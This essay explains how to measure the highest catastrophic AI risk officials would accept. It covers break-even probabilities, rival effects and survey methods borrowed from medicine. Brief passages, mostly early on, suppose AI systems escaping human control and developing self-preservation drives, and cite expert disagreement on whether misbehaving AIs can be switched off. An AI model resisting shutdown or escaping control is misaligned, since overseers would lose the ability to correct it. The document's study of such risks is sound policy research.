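# Measuring How Much Catastrophic AI Risk Decision-Makers Would Accept

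## Asking how much risk is acceptable instead of how likely it is

Advanced AI systems could bring large gains in science, industry and defence, but they could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists acquire biological weapons or by escaping human control. Most surveys about such catastrophes ask for a risk estimate, which is a person's judgement of how likely a stated harm is. People in the field often call their own estimate their "p(doom)". Far fewer surveys ask for a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person would accept for a stated benefit. Decision-makers act on some tolerance even if they have never put a number on it. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a company that starts a large training run or releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk.

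Suppose two officials must advise their government on whether to go ahead with a powerful new AI system. Both have read the same test reports and estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe. One recommends proceeding because she would accept a risk of up to 10% for what the system offers, while the other recommends stopping because his limit is 0.1%. More testing probably won't resolve their disagreement, since they would still make opposite recommendations at any shared estimate between 0.1% and 10%. An estimate outside that range would lead them to the same recommendation, but they would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. To settle that, they would have to argue about how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the good the system would do, or whether it is fair to expose people to the risk when they stand to gain little.

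Now suppose two officials would both accept a 1% risk, but one estimates the risk at 0.2% and the other at 5%. Their values don't differ in any way that matters here, so they need evidence about how the system behaves in tests, whether its safeguards hold, and whether operators could shut it down.

Real disputes about estimates do depend on beliefs of this kind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that published figures range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of belief. Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Experts in the opposing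 cluster expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. These are mostly claims about how machines will behave, so experiments can provide evidence about them.

Field's survey measured agreement with statements and did not ask respondents how much risk they would accept. It did ask when people should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and the answers correlated with respondents' factual beliefs. On a five-point scale of agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", respondents who wanted such systems soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted them never built averaged 1.8. The apparent difference in caution may partly reflect different beliefs about what an off switch would do.

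The risk a person would accept is easy to mistake for the risk that person expects. In a 2023 post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the maximum probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson's own parameter, according to the post, might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this tolerance for an estimate, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson thought the probability of doom was "merely" 2%. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson denied having said so, but then gave the same figure, about 2%, as an estimate of the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. Survey designers can avoid this confusion by asking for both numbers, as Tkeshelashvili,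 Verma and colleagues (2026) did in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of American security practitioners.

### The break-even probability

A tolerance of 10% or 0.1% can look like a number plucked from the air. A little arithmetic ties it to something firmer. Set the value of refusing, with everything staying as it is, at zero. Let *B* be the value of the benefit if all goes well, *L* the size of the loss if catastrophe comes (in the same units), and *p* the probability of catastrophe. Assume that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit. Proceeding then gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so on average it beats refusing when

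(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), and dividing gives

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, *p\**. At this probability of harm, accepting and refusing are equally good by the chooser's own values. If the benefit is worth 1 and the loss 999, then *p\** = 1/1000, or 0.1%. At that risk, the expected gain (0.999 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.001 × 999).

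Only the ratio of loss to benefit matters, so nobody has to settle on a unit. The formula can also be rearranged to give that ratio: *L*/*B* = 1/*p\** − 1. If the officials' limits are their break-even points, the cautious official, at 0.1%, regards the catastrophe as 999 times as bad as the benefit is good, and the bold official, at 10%, regards it as nine times as bad. They can then argue about these ratios. Nine times seems strangely low for a catastrophe that kills millions, unless the bold official thinks the system would do an enormous amount of good, and others can press her to say what that good is.

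A similar rule is well known in medicine, where doctors must often decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the rule. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

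The clinical threshold is a minimum probability of disease for acting, whereas *p\** is a maximum probability of catastrophe. The clinical equivalent of *p\** is therefore the highest acceptable probability that the patient is healthy, since that is the probability that treatment does harm. It equals 1 − *H*/(*B* + *H*), or *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is the expression for *p\** with *H* in place of *L*.

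In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added testing to the doctor's choice between treating and withholding treatment, an option that discussions of AI risk tend to omit. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats immediately above the upper one, and tests before deciding in between. An official facing a new AI system is often in that middle region, where a few months of evaluation would be more useful than an immediate yes or no. If a question offers only "proceed" and "refuse", the official has to make a choice that they might sensibly postpone.

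In medicine, real tolerances don't follow the formula closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They also note that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model rests. Even so, *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* proposes eliciting a decision-maker's preferences through this kind of threshold probability. The break-even probability is therefore best treated as a benchmark. An official who values the gain at 1 and the loss at 999 has a break-even probability of 0.1%, but she might refuse even a 0.05% risk because the people exposed to it never agreed to it, and her refusal would not necessarily be a mistake.

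A tolerance can rule an activity in or out only when someone compares it with an estimate of the risk. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful for that, and Koessler and colleagues likewise call AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable". This seriously limits what anyone can do with a tolerance today, but it doesn't make the tolerance meaningless. A government that would accept no more than a 0.1% risk can require the developer to show that the risk is below that line, and can refuse permission if the developer has no convincing evidence.

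### Fixing the benefit or fixing the risk

The inequality links a risk to a benefit, so a researcher can fix one and solve for the other. Fixing the benefit and varying the risk gives the maximum acceptable risk, the number studies use to report risk tolerance. Doing the reverse gives willingness to accept, the smallest benefit for which a person would take on a given added risk. For someone who puts the loss at 999, a 1% risk breaks even when the benefit is worth about 10.1 units. If a person follows the formula strictly, both methods give the same trade-off between risk and benefit.

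Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up, in money, time or advantage, to reduce an existing risk by a given amount. If an official would delay a system by at most six months to reduce its risk from 2% to 1%, their willingness to pay for that reduction is six months. What people would give up to reduce a risk often differs widely from what they would demand to accept it, which is one of the wording effects that a survey has to account for.

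### What happens if the answer is no

The derivation assumes that refusing leaves everything as it is. Officials who deal with AI often believe instead that a rival will go ahead if their own country declines. This is the main conceptual objection to measuring tolerance at all. If the number depends on what respondents expect to follow a refusal, it reflects their beliefs about the world as well as their values, and may not be cleanly separate from estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

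The arithmetic bears the objection out. Keep the cautious official's values at *B* = 1 and *L* = 999, but let him believe that refusal carries a probability *q* that a rival builds the same system and causes the same catastrophe. Refusing is now worth −*qL* instead of zero, and the break-even probability becomes

*p\** = (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

With *q* at 9.9%, this comes to about 10%. The cautious official now accepts as much risk as the bold one, though his values haven't changed. So the opening dispute might have been about a foreign government's plans rather than values, in which case intelligence reports could have settled it.

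This result also assumes that the official's country would eliminate the rival's risk entirely by going first. If the rival would instead proceed either way, with the same 9.9% chance of disaster, its risk is present in both options and cancels out of the comparison. The break-even value of *p*, now the separate risk that the official's own system adds, then drops back to 0.1%. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a weaker argument for accepting risk than it sounds, unless going ahead would stop them or falling behind is itself a heavy loss.

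In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, so "there is no single all-purpose number" that expresses the acceptable risk for a society. They thought that debates become much clearer when participants try to separate questions of fact from questions of value, but that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values depend partly on what they believe about the facts and also affect which facts they look for.

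The question can specify the alternative to taking the risk, as health researchers routinely do. In *Risk thresholds for patients to switch between daily tablets and biweekly infusions*, a study of liver cancer treatment, patients were told to assume that the two medicines worked equally well and that any side effects not covered by the question were the same for both. *Different diseases, different needs*, on gene therapy for rare inherited disorders, includes the alternative in its definition of risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk that a patient finds acceptable compared with the current standard of care. For AI, a researcher could give an official the same choice twice, first assuming that no other country will build such a system for ten years, then assuming that a rival will build one next year whatever happens. The difference between the answers would show how much of the official's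 risk tolerance is due to the rival.

This seems good enough to make the measurement usable, though some respondents may not accept the premise. A patient can easily suppose that two drugs have the same side effects, but an official who has spent twenty years expecting a rival to cheat may go on expecting it even when asked to assume otherwise. It would be worth asking respondents afterwards whether they accepted the premise.

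### What a complete question must specify

A question about risk tolerance has to specify the harm, the period, the benefit, who bears the risk and what the alternative is.

The harm needs to be specified first because the usual terms are loose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A person could reasonably accept very different probabilities of each. The other risks that accompany the stated harm also matter. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) warns that a conventional maximum acceptable risk covers one harm and assumes the other risks stay fixed, although patients have to accept a treatment's risks as a bundle. Similarly, an official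 who would accept a 1% risk of a cyber disaster and a 1% risk of an engineered pandemic hasn't necessarily agreed to accept both at once.

A percentage is close to useless without a time period or the number of times the risk will be taken. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) supposes that a company accepts Aaronson's 2% risk for one model release. The same limit would presumably apply to its next release and to every competitor's releases. If each release actually carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half at the 35th release.

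The same risk figure can be repeated with a different benefit attached. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström retells it as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would see no good enough reason to halt AI development, and the benefit becomes the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Someone might well accept a 2% risk for that rescue but only a far smaller one for a theory of quantum gravity. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, objects on similar grounds to calling any risk negligible without considering the benefits of the technology that creates it.

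Fischhoff adds that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies, Häggström complains, have not asked the rest of humanity. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would block almost any large project, so individual consent as used in medicine can't simply be applied here. But a question about acceptable risk can still state whether the danger falls on the respondent, on soldiers who volunteered or on people abroad who won't benefit.

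*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* provides a good model. Participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. They could do nothing, with no side effects, or take a treatment for one year that would cut the chance to 20% but carried risks. The researchers then raised or lowered one risk at a time until the participant switched choices, which is called the threshold technique. The design works well as a model because participants know the possible harms, how long they would be exposed to them, the benefit, and the alternative, and they are deciding about risks to themselves.

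An equally complete question for an official might be: "Your government can deploy an AI system that would cut the time it takes to find and repair flaws in its critical networks from months to days. Over the next ten years, the system has some chance of causing an event that kills more than 10 million people, most of them in other countries. If your government declines, its networks stay as vulnerable as they are now, and no other state deploys such a system in that time. What is the highest chance of that event at which you would still deploy the system?"

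## Question formats that measure the highest acceptable risk

In the cyber-defence question above, officials name a number directly. With a dozen busy officials, there may be time for nothing else. In the other formats, officials choose between options and researchers infer the number from their choices, which takes longer and requires more assumptions. The same people can give very different limits in different formats, so a reported tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing which question was asked.

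### The direct open question

The respondent reads a description of the harm, the benefit and the alternative, then writes down a percentage. The researcher records that percentage as the maximum acceptable risk without further calculation.

Some researchers have respondents choose from a list of risks instead of writing in their own number. In *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, patients imagined a treatment that would either restore them to full health or kill them, and picked the highest risk of death they would accept from a list that rose in steps of five percentage points. That list would be too coarse for catastrophic AI risk, because an official whose limit is 0.1% would have to choose between 0% and 5%.

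An empty box allows any answer, but few people have practice in telling 0.01% from 0.001%. Someone without a settled limit may write a round number or one they have read somewhere. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* raises this worry about doctors, whose answers to written cases may simply match the thresholds in existing guidelines. Respondents may also give answers they think others would approve of. Thresholds from the written cases were systematically lower than those from a group exercise in which participants weighed the harms against each other. The group exercise was also flawed, because some participants responded only to the severity of the harm and argued hard for avoiding death even where it was improbable.

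An official could easily do the same with a figure from their own agency's policy. The medical researchers' remedy is to tell participants to answer as though no guidelines existed, and an AI survey could include that instruction in one sentence.

### Comparison with a familiar hazard

A researcher can also avoid small percentages by asking how safe an AI system should be compared with a familiar technology, as an Australian survey did with commercial aviation. The answer scale might run from "less safe" through "equally safe" to "a thousand times safer". The researcher then divides the known risk of the familiar technology by the chosen multiple. If a certain kind of dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, an official who wants AI to be ten times safer accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 10,000 over ten years.

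Converting an answer such as "ten times safer than a dam" into a probability goes wrong if the respondent and the researcher have different failure rates in mind. An official who believes that dams fail ten times as often as they do would accept ten times the risk that the researcher records. Researchers can fix this by stating the rate in the question. Choosing the unit for the rate is harder. Aviation risk can be expressed per flight, but nobody knows whether the AI equivalent is a query, a model release or a year of operation.

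The sizes of the harms don't match either. If an air crash kills 200 people and an AI catastrophe kills 10 million, equal probabilities mean 50,000 times as many expected deaths from AI. People tolerate the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere. Unless the question also states how the AI system would benefit them, their answer reflects the benefits of air travel and doesn't measure their tolerance for AI risk.

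### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The researcher changes the odds until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Health economists use the method to put a value on living with an illness. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, asked members of the British public to choose between ten years with seizures and a gamble that would lead to either ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week. On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the value of living with the illness equals the chance of perfect health at which the respondent is indifferent. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals* gives the example of a person who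 can't decide whether to take a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of full health, which puts the value at 0.9.

For risk tolerance, the 10% is the interesting part. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* writes the point of indifference as

*U*(baseline) = *p* × *U*(lose) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(win),

where *p* is the probability of the worse outcome. Solving this for *p* gives the break-even probability. In the official's case the certain option is to refuse the system and leave the networks as vulnerable as they are. The gamble is to deploy it.

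The researcher can present the choices one at a time, alternating between high and low odds, a format Robinson and colleagues call "ping pong". They instead used a choice list, a table of eleven rows in which the risk of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. Respondents marked their preference in every row, and the software prevented them from switching back and forth. The list is quick to complete online, but preventing such switches hides contradictory answers that would have revealed a confused respondent. An interviewer can notice this confusion in person. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer demonstrated the task with blindness as an example, then lowered the chance of the best outcome until the participant chose the certain option.

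Weighing a seizure that lasts one day against immediate death is extremely difficult, so Robinson and colleagues expected biased answers, a problem any AI survey would share. They therefore used a chained gamble, which puts a third outcome between the two. Respondents first valued a severe but survivable illness against perfect health and death, and then valued the seizure against perfect health and that illness. If the severe illness has value *H* and the respondent is indifferent in the second gamble at a probability *p* of perfect health, the seizure's value is *p* + (1 − *p*)*H*. The average value of the severe illness was 0.318, so a respondent who gave it that value and was indifferent at 50% would value the seizure at about 0.66.

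Comparing a modest gain in network security with the deaths of 10 million people is at least as lopsided. A researcher could split the comparison in two by adding an outcome of intermediate severity, such as a week-long national blackout. Suppose an official would accept up to a 5% chance of the blackout in exchange for the security gain, and up to a 0.01% chance of the catastrophe to avoid an otherwise certain blackout. By the break-even formula, the first answer implies that the blackout is 19 times as bad as the gain is good. The second implies that the catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as the blackout, and so 190,000 times as bad as the gain is good. His break-even probability for the original comparison is therefore about 0.0005%, and he never had to judge a probability that small. The drawback is that errors multiply. If each answer is three times too high, the result is about nine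 times too high.

The standard gamble assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and often they don't. Prospect theory, a description of how people actually choose under risk, includes two departures that matter here. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured both tendencies in 99 students and corrected their answers. Leaving out the weighting of probabilities, their corrected value is

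*p* / (*p* + *λ*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is now the chance of full health and *λ* is the extra weight on losses. Take someone who accepts at most a 10% risk of death and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. The usual method gives the illness a value of 0.9, but the corrected value is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. If that person weighed gains and losses equally, they would accept a risk of 18%. Loss aversion has nearly halved the stated limit.

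It is debatable whether anyone should apply this correction to an official. Lipman and colleagues do not claim that loss aversion is irrational. The uncorrected 10% better predicts which systems the official would approve, since she will presumably be just as averse to losses when she makes the decision. The correction is more useful for estimating how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be.

### The threshold technique

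In the threshold technique, the researcher holds the benefit fixed, varies the risk, and records the highest risk the respondent accepts and the lowest one they refuse. *Using the threshold technique to elicit patient preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) reviews 43 medical studies that used this method under various names.

For catastrophic risks, the first steps between the risk levels have to be large, because officials' limits may differ by factors of a thousand. For example, a researcher might ask an official about the cyber-defence system, with its benefit fixed at repairing flaws in days instead of months. The researcher starts at a 1% risk over ten years, raises or lowers it by a factor of ten at a time until the official's answer changes, and then asks about risks between the last two levels.

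| Risk offered | Answer | Where the limit must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Refuse | Below 1% |
| 0.1% | Accept | Between 0.1% and 1% |
| 0.3% | Accept | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 0.5% | Refuse | Between 0.3% and 0.5% |

The third offer is 0.3% because that is about three times the accepted risk and about a third of the refused one. The result is an interval and should be reported as one. For example, *Different diseases, different needs* recorded a tolerance of "5–10%" for a patient who accepted a 5% risk of severe side effects but refused 10%.

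Researchers who want a single figure can take the midpoint of the interval, but in a wide interval the result depends on how they calculate it. If the official had stopped after two questions, the ordinary average of 0.1% and 1% would be 0.55%, while the geometric mean, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios, would be 0.32%. The geometric mean makes more sense when the steps are factors of ten. For a group, researchers can use interval regression, which estimates the average limit that best fits everyone's intervals. The liver cancer study *Risk thresholds for patients to switch between daily tablets and biweekly infusions* used interval regression separately for each side effect.

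The lowest and highest risks in the series need follow-up questions. An official who refuses 0.0001% might accept a tenth of that, or no risk at all. In *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023) asked people who refused the lowest risk whether they would accept any risk, and asked people who accepted the highest risk to write down their maximum. The top end of their data therefore mixes two formats, and they warn that answers to an open question may differ from limits found through choices.

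The method gives a limit for each person, which is useful when there are only a few dozen senior officials to survey. According to Veldwijk and colleagues, a typical threshold study has fewer than 100 respondents, while a discrete choice experiment usually has 100 to 300. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, a plan for a study of the rare bleeding disorder haemophilia, made a low minimum sample size one of its criteria for choosing among nine methods. A survey of national security officials would also have few potential respondents.

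#### How the first number pulls the answer

When respondents answer a series of questions, their final answers tend to be too close to the starting value, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, measured it with a related method, the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in poor health. They randomly assigned 484 Norwegians to one of eleven starting values, which then moved one step at a time. The average answer differed by 0.37 between the lowest and highest starting values, on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). The difference was still 0.19 after the researchers excluded people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

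The evidence from threshold studies is more mixed. Hauber and Coulter describe four that varied the starting level and found no statistically significant effect. In a fifth, about resuscitation, answers did depend on whether the series began with the best or the worst prospect. Hauber and Coulter suggest that the effect may depend on how hypothetical the choice is. If so, it is probably strong in AI surveys, since a patient may know roughly how risky a real drug is, but an official has no such reference point for an AI catastrophe. An official who is unsure whether to accept risks between 0.01% and 1% could give an answer near either end of that range, depending on whether the series began at 10% or at 0.001%.

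Surveys can randomise the starting value and report the results for each one. This won't remove the starting value's effect on answers, but it will show readers how large the effect is. Comparisons between risks are more reliable than absolute numbers. In the Norwegian study, the starting value had little effect on the order of the eight illnesses or the distances between them, so a survey that starts every series at the same risk could probably still show which catastrophe officials tolerate least.

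### The discrete choice experiment

A discrete choice experiment records only which options respondents choose, without asking them to state a limit. Each respondent sees two or more options that differ in several features at once, picks one, and then does the same with a new set. An official might choose between a system that repairs flaws in three days but adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and one that takes three weeks but adds 0.5 points, or might refuse both. Veldwijk and colleagues created 60 such choices about preventing rheumatoid arthritis and gave each participant 15.

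To get from picks to a number, researchers assume that each option has a utility for the respondent and that people choose the option with the highest utility. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* traces this to the economists Kelvin Lancaster and Daniel McFadden. The utility has a part that depends on the listed features and a random part that covers everything the researcher can't see:

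*U* = *V* + random part.

For the official, with the value of refusing set at zero, the systematic part of a system's utility might be

*V* = *b* − *c* × *r*,

where *b* is the utility of the benefit, *r* is the added risk in percentage points and *c* is the disutility of each point. In the commonest version of the model, the probability that the official deploys the system instead of refusing it is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*V*)). A computer finds the values of *b* and *c* that best fit the observed picks. The maximum acceptable risk is the value of *r* at which *V* is zero:

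maximum acceptable risk = utility of the benefit / disutility of one unit of risk.

If the benefit adds 0.9 to *V* and each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.3, the maximum acceptable risk is 0.9/0.3 = 3 percentage points. With an added risk of 1 point, *V* is 0.6 and the model predicts that 65% of choices go to deployment. At 5 points it predicts 35%. At 3 points it predicts exactly half, so a limit set at a group's "maximum acceptable risk" would allow a level of risk that the group turns down as often as it accepts.

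Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated a highest acceptable risk in *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Trade-Offs Toward Prophylactic Treatment Among Adult Patients With Hemophilia A*. For Chinese patients, cutting bleeds from twelve a year to none raised a treatment's value by 3.64, and each percentage point of risk of an immune reaction to the treatment lowered it by 0.79. Dividing 3.64 by 0.79 shows that these patients would accept up to 4.6 percentage points of added risk in exchange for eliminating the bleeds.

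#### Beyond the tested risks

The highest risk Wang and colleagues showed participants was 4%, so their estimate of 4.6 points is slightly outside the data. The calculation assumes that participants would weigh the next point of risk as heavily as the earlier ones, but their choices can't confirm this.

The official's figures show how much the limit can depend on assumptions about risks the survey didn't test. Suppose the survey tested risks only up to 2 points. Those 2 points offset 0.6 of the benefit's 0.9, leaving 0.3. The same data would fit any of three assumptions about further points. If each also offsets 0.3, the limit is 3 points. If further points alarm people more and offset 0.6 each, the limit is 2.5. If people have stopped noticing the difference and further points offset 0.1 each, the limit is 5.

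Veldwijk and colleagues gave the same 982 people a choice experiment and a threshold series. For an identical benefit, the choice experiment implied that people would accept 50.8 percentage points of added risk of mild side effects, while the threshold series gave 18.1. The choice experiment tested no risk above 10%, so the researchers got 50.8 by extrapolating from the two highest levels in a straight line. They suspect that the threshold answers were also inaccurate, because the series began at 5% and may have anchored people there. The two methods agreed within their margins of error for serious infections and serious side effects, which is mildly reassuring for a survey about catastrophes, although these estimates were also above the highest risks tested.

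Even within the tested range, the analyst has to assume how the effect of risk on choices changes as the risk increases. Gonzalez and Boeri (2021) applied several common assumptions to 187 respondents' choices about cancer treatment in *The impact of the risk functional form assumptions on maximum acceptable risk*. The estimated limits on acceptable risk changed only a little, but enough to lead to different conclusions about whether a treatment was acceptable.

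The risks shown on an AI survey's choice cards need to cover the range in which the limit is likely to lie, and a small threshold study beforehand could find that range. Respondents find it easier to choose between risks of 1% and 5% than between 0.001% and 0.005%, so a researcher might test only the larger risks and extrapolate to the smaller ones. This assumes that respondents would mind an increase from zero to 0.001% a thousandth as much as an increase from 1% to 2%, but someone who objects to any chance of human extinction would not answer that way.

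### Several risks accepted together

An advanced AI system might enable deliberate misuse, cause an accident or escape human control. A system can stay below an official's separate limit for each of these risks and still be unacceptable, because each limit is the amount of that risk alone that would offset the system's entire benefit. Fairchild and colleagues point out that justifying two risks at their separate limits would take double the benefit. Their alternative, the simultaneous maximum acceptable risk threshold, is the set of all combinations of risks whose total disutility equals the benefit.

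If every percentage point of a given risk costs the same, the rule is simple. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the three risks, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ the limits found separately. The combination is acceptable when

*r*₁/*M*₁ + *r*₂/*M*₂ + *r*₃/*M*₃ ≤ 1.

Each fraction is the share of the benefit that one risk uses up. Suppose the official whose benefit is worth 0.9 assigns a loss of 0.3 to each percentage point of misuse risk, 0.45 to each point of accident risk and 0.9 to each point of loss-of-control risk. Her limits for each risk alone are then 3, 2 and 1 points. If a developer offers a system with risks of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, each risk is at half its limit, but the three losses add up to one and a half times the benefit, so she should turn the system down.

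The sum works only when each added percentage point of a risk is equally bad. In an example from Fairchild and colleagues, a treatment's benefit is worth 5 and each point of either side effect subtracts 0.5, so the limit for each side effect alone is 10%. A treatment with 5% of each is just acceptable, and one with 7% of each is not. If the first few points are the worst, even 3.5% of each is too much, although 3.5% of one alone would be acceptable. If the later points are the worst, 7% of each is acceptable. In real data on heart failure devices, Fairchild and colleagues found that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations curved one way in some places and the other way elsewhere, so no shortcut would have been reliable.

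Two complications are specific to AI. First, if all three routes lead to the same harm, say more than 10 million deaths, an official who cares only about the deaths has a single limit on the total probability. But many people would probably weigh a terrorist attack differently from a system that nobody can switch off, so they would need to rate the severity of each separately. Second, the estimates can overlap. Thieves who steal a model might misuse it and then lose control of it, and adding the two risks would count that scenario twice.

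A threshold series can't reveal joint limits, because it varies one risk at a time. A choice experiment can, but Fairchild and colleagues note that such experiments typically include no more than two or three risks, to avoid overloading respondents. A simpler check is to show all the risks together at the end. In the liver cancer study, most patients preferred tablets to an infusion when the risks were equal, but about three-quarters chose the infusion when they saw all the side effects together. After three separate series, an official could look at a single system with all three risks at her stated limits and say whether she would still deploy it. If she would not, her separate limits can't be combined into a joint policy.

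### Answers without real stakes

Economists use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to give people a reason to state their true limits. The respondent names the highest risk they would accept for a prize, and the researcher then draws a risk at random. If the drawn risk is at or below the stated limit, the respondent plays the gamble at the drawn risk. Otherwise nothing happens. Respondents do best by stating their true limit, because someone whose limit is 3% but who says 5% might have to play at 4%, which is more risk than they would accept, and someone who says 1% might miss a gamble at 2% that they would have liked.

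Researchers can't offer officials a real choice about risking a catastrophe. They could use small sums of money, but an official's willingness to risk losing £50 is poor evidence of how much pandemic risk they would accept. The answers therefore remain hypothetical, which is known to bias them. When experiments make the same offer to two groups, people asked to imagine the offer usually say they would pay more than people using real money actually pay. In lottery experiments, people become more cautious as real stakes rise, but much less so when the stakes are imaginary. Surveys might therefore overstate how much risk officials would accept. But officials who want to look responsible have an incentive to give a tiny number, since their answer has no consequences, and might approve a much riskier system if a rival appeared to be ahead. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

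Health researchers can reduce the problem by modeling their questions on real decisions. The liver cancer study based its choices on two drugs that patients might actually receive, though the researchers caution that stated and actual choices can differ. AI surveys have fewer real decisions to draw on, but they could describe a procurement decision like those respondents really make, with the usual documents and a deadline.

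Consistency checks can at least find respondents who weren't paying attention. Before patients could continue, Wang and colleagues required them to say how many people in 100 a 4% risk would affect. They also repeated one of the choices later, and 10 of the 113 patients who finished answered it inconsistently. The researchers also looked for people who always followed a single feature, such as the fewest bleeds, since those respondents aren't making trade-offs. Such screening seems worthwhile, because in the Norwegian results the starting value had about twice as much influence before the exclusions as after them.

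Asking the same people again some weeks later is a more demanding test. Hauber and Coulter report that stability was fair to good in several studies, but in one, 85% of the limits were lower in a second interview about six weeks after the first. If an official's limit drops from 1% to 0.1% between two interviews, a single interview would have made the limit look firmer than it was. A stable answer isn't necessarily sincere, because an official can repeat a respectable figure for years and then abandon it in a real crisis.

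Consequential wording, the closest available substitute for real stakes, tells respondents that their answers will influence an actual decision, for example because the office drafting a national risk threshold will receive the results. This gives them a reason to take the question seriously, but also a reason to bargain. An official who expects the office to loosen whatever number it receives may name a stricter one than she believes in. The statement must also be true, and senior officials can find out more easily than most respondents if it isn't.

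## Evidence from health

Health researchers have measured more risk tolerances than researchers in any other field, usually by asking people who are ill, or could become ill, about treatments a doctor might one day offer them. The results vary widely. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025) estimated that most of the surveyed American patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from a treatment that gave them two more years before a relapse. In *Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 56% of the surveyed eczema patients would not accept even a risk below 0.1% of severe reactions, such as cancer, in exchange for a near-complete recovery. Anyone borrowing a risk tolerance from medicine for AI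 policy could find support for very different numbers, so it matters how researchers arrived at each one.

### How much risk patients accept

The myeloma patients weighed two kinds of treatment. Maintenance drugs can cause fatigue and other side effects for years. CAR-T therapy, which uses a patient's own re-engineered immune cells, may hold off the cancer for a long time without further drugs, but its main dangers come in the first few months. Sutphin and colleagues recruited 176 patients from a cancer registry at Duke University and gave each eight choices between an unnamed "Treatment A" and "Treatment B". The treatments differed in the years before relapse, how much side effects limited daily activities, the risk of a ten-day hospital stay for severe complications, and the risk of death within three months. The risk of death went up to 10%, well above that of real early treatments, so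 that the researchers could find the highest risk patients would accept without extrapolating.

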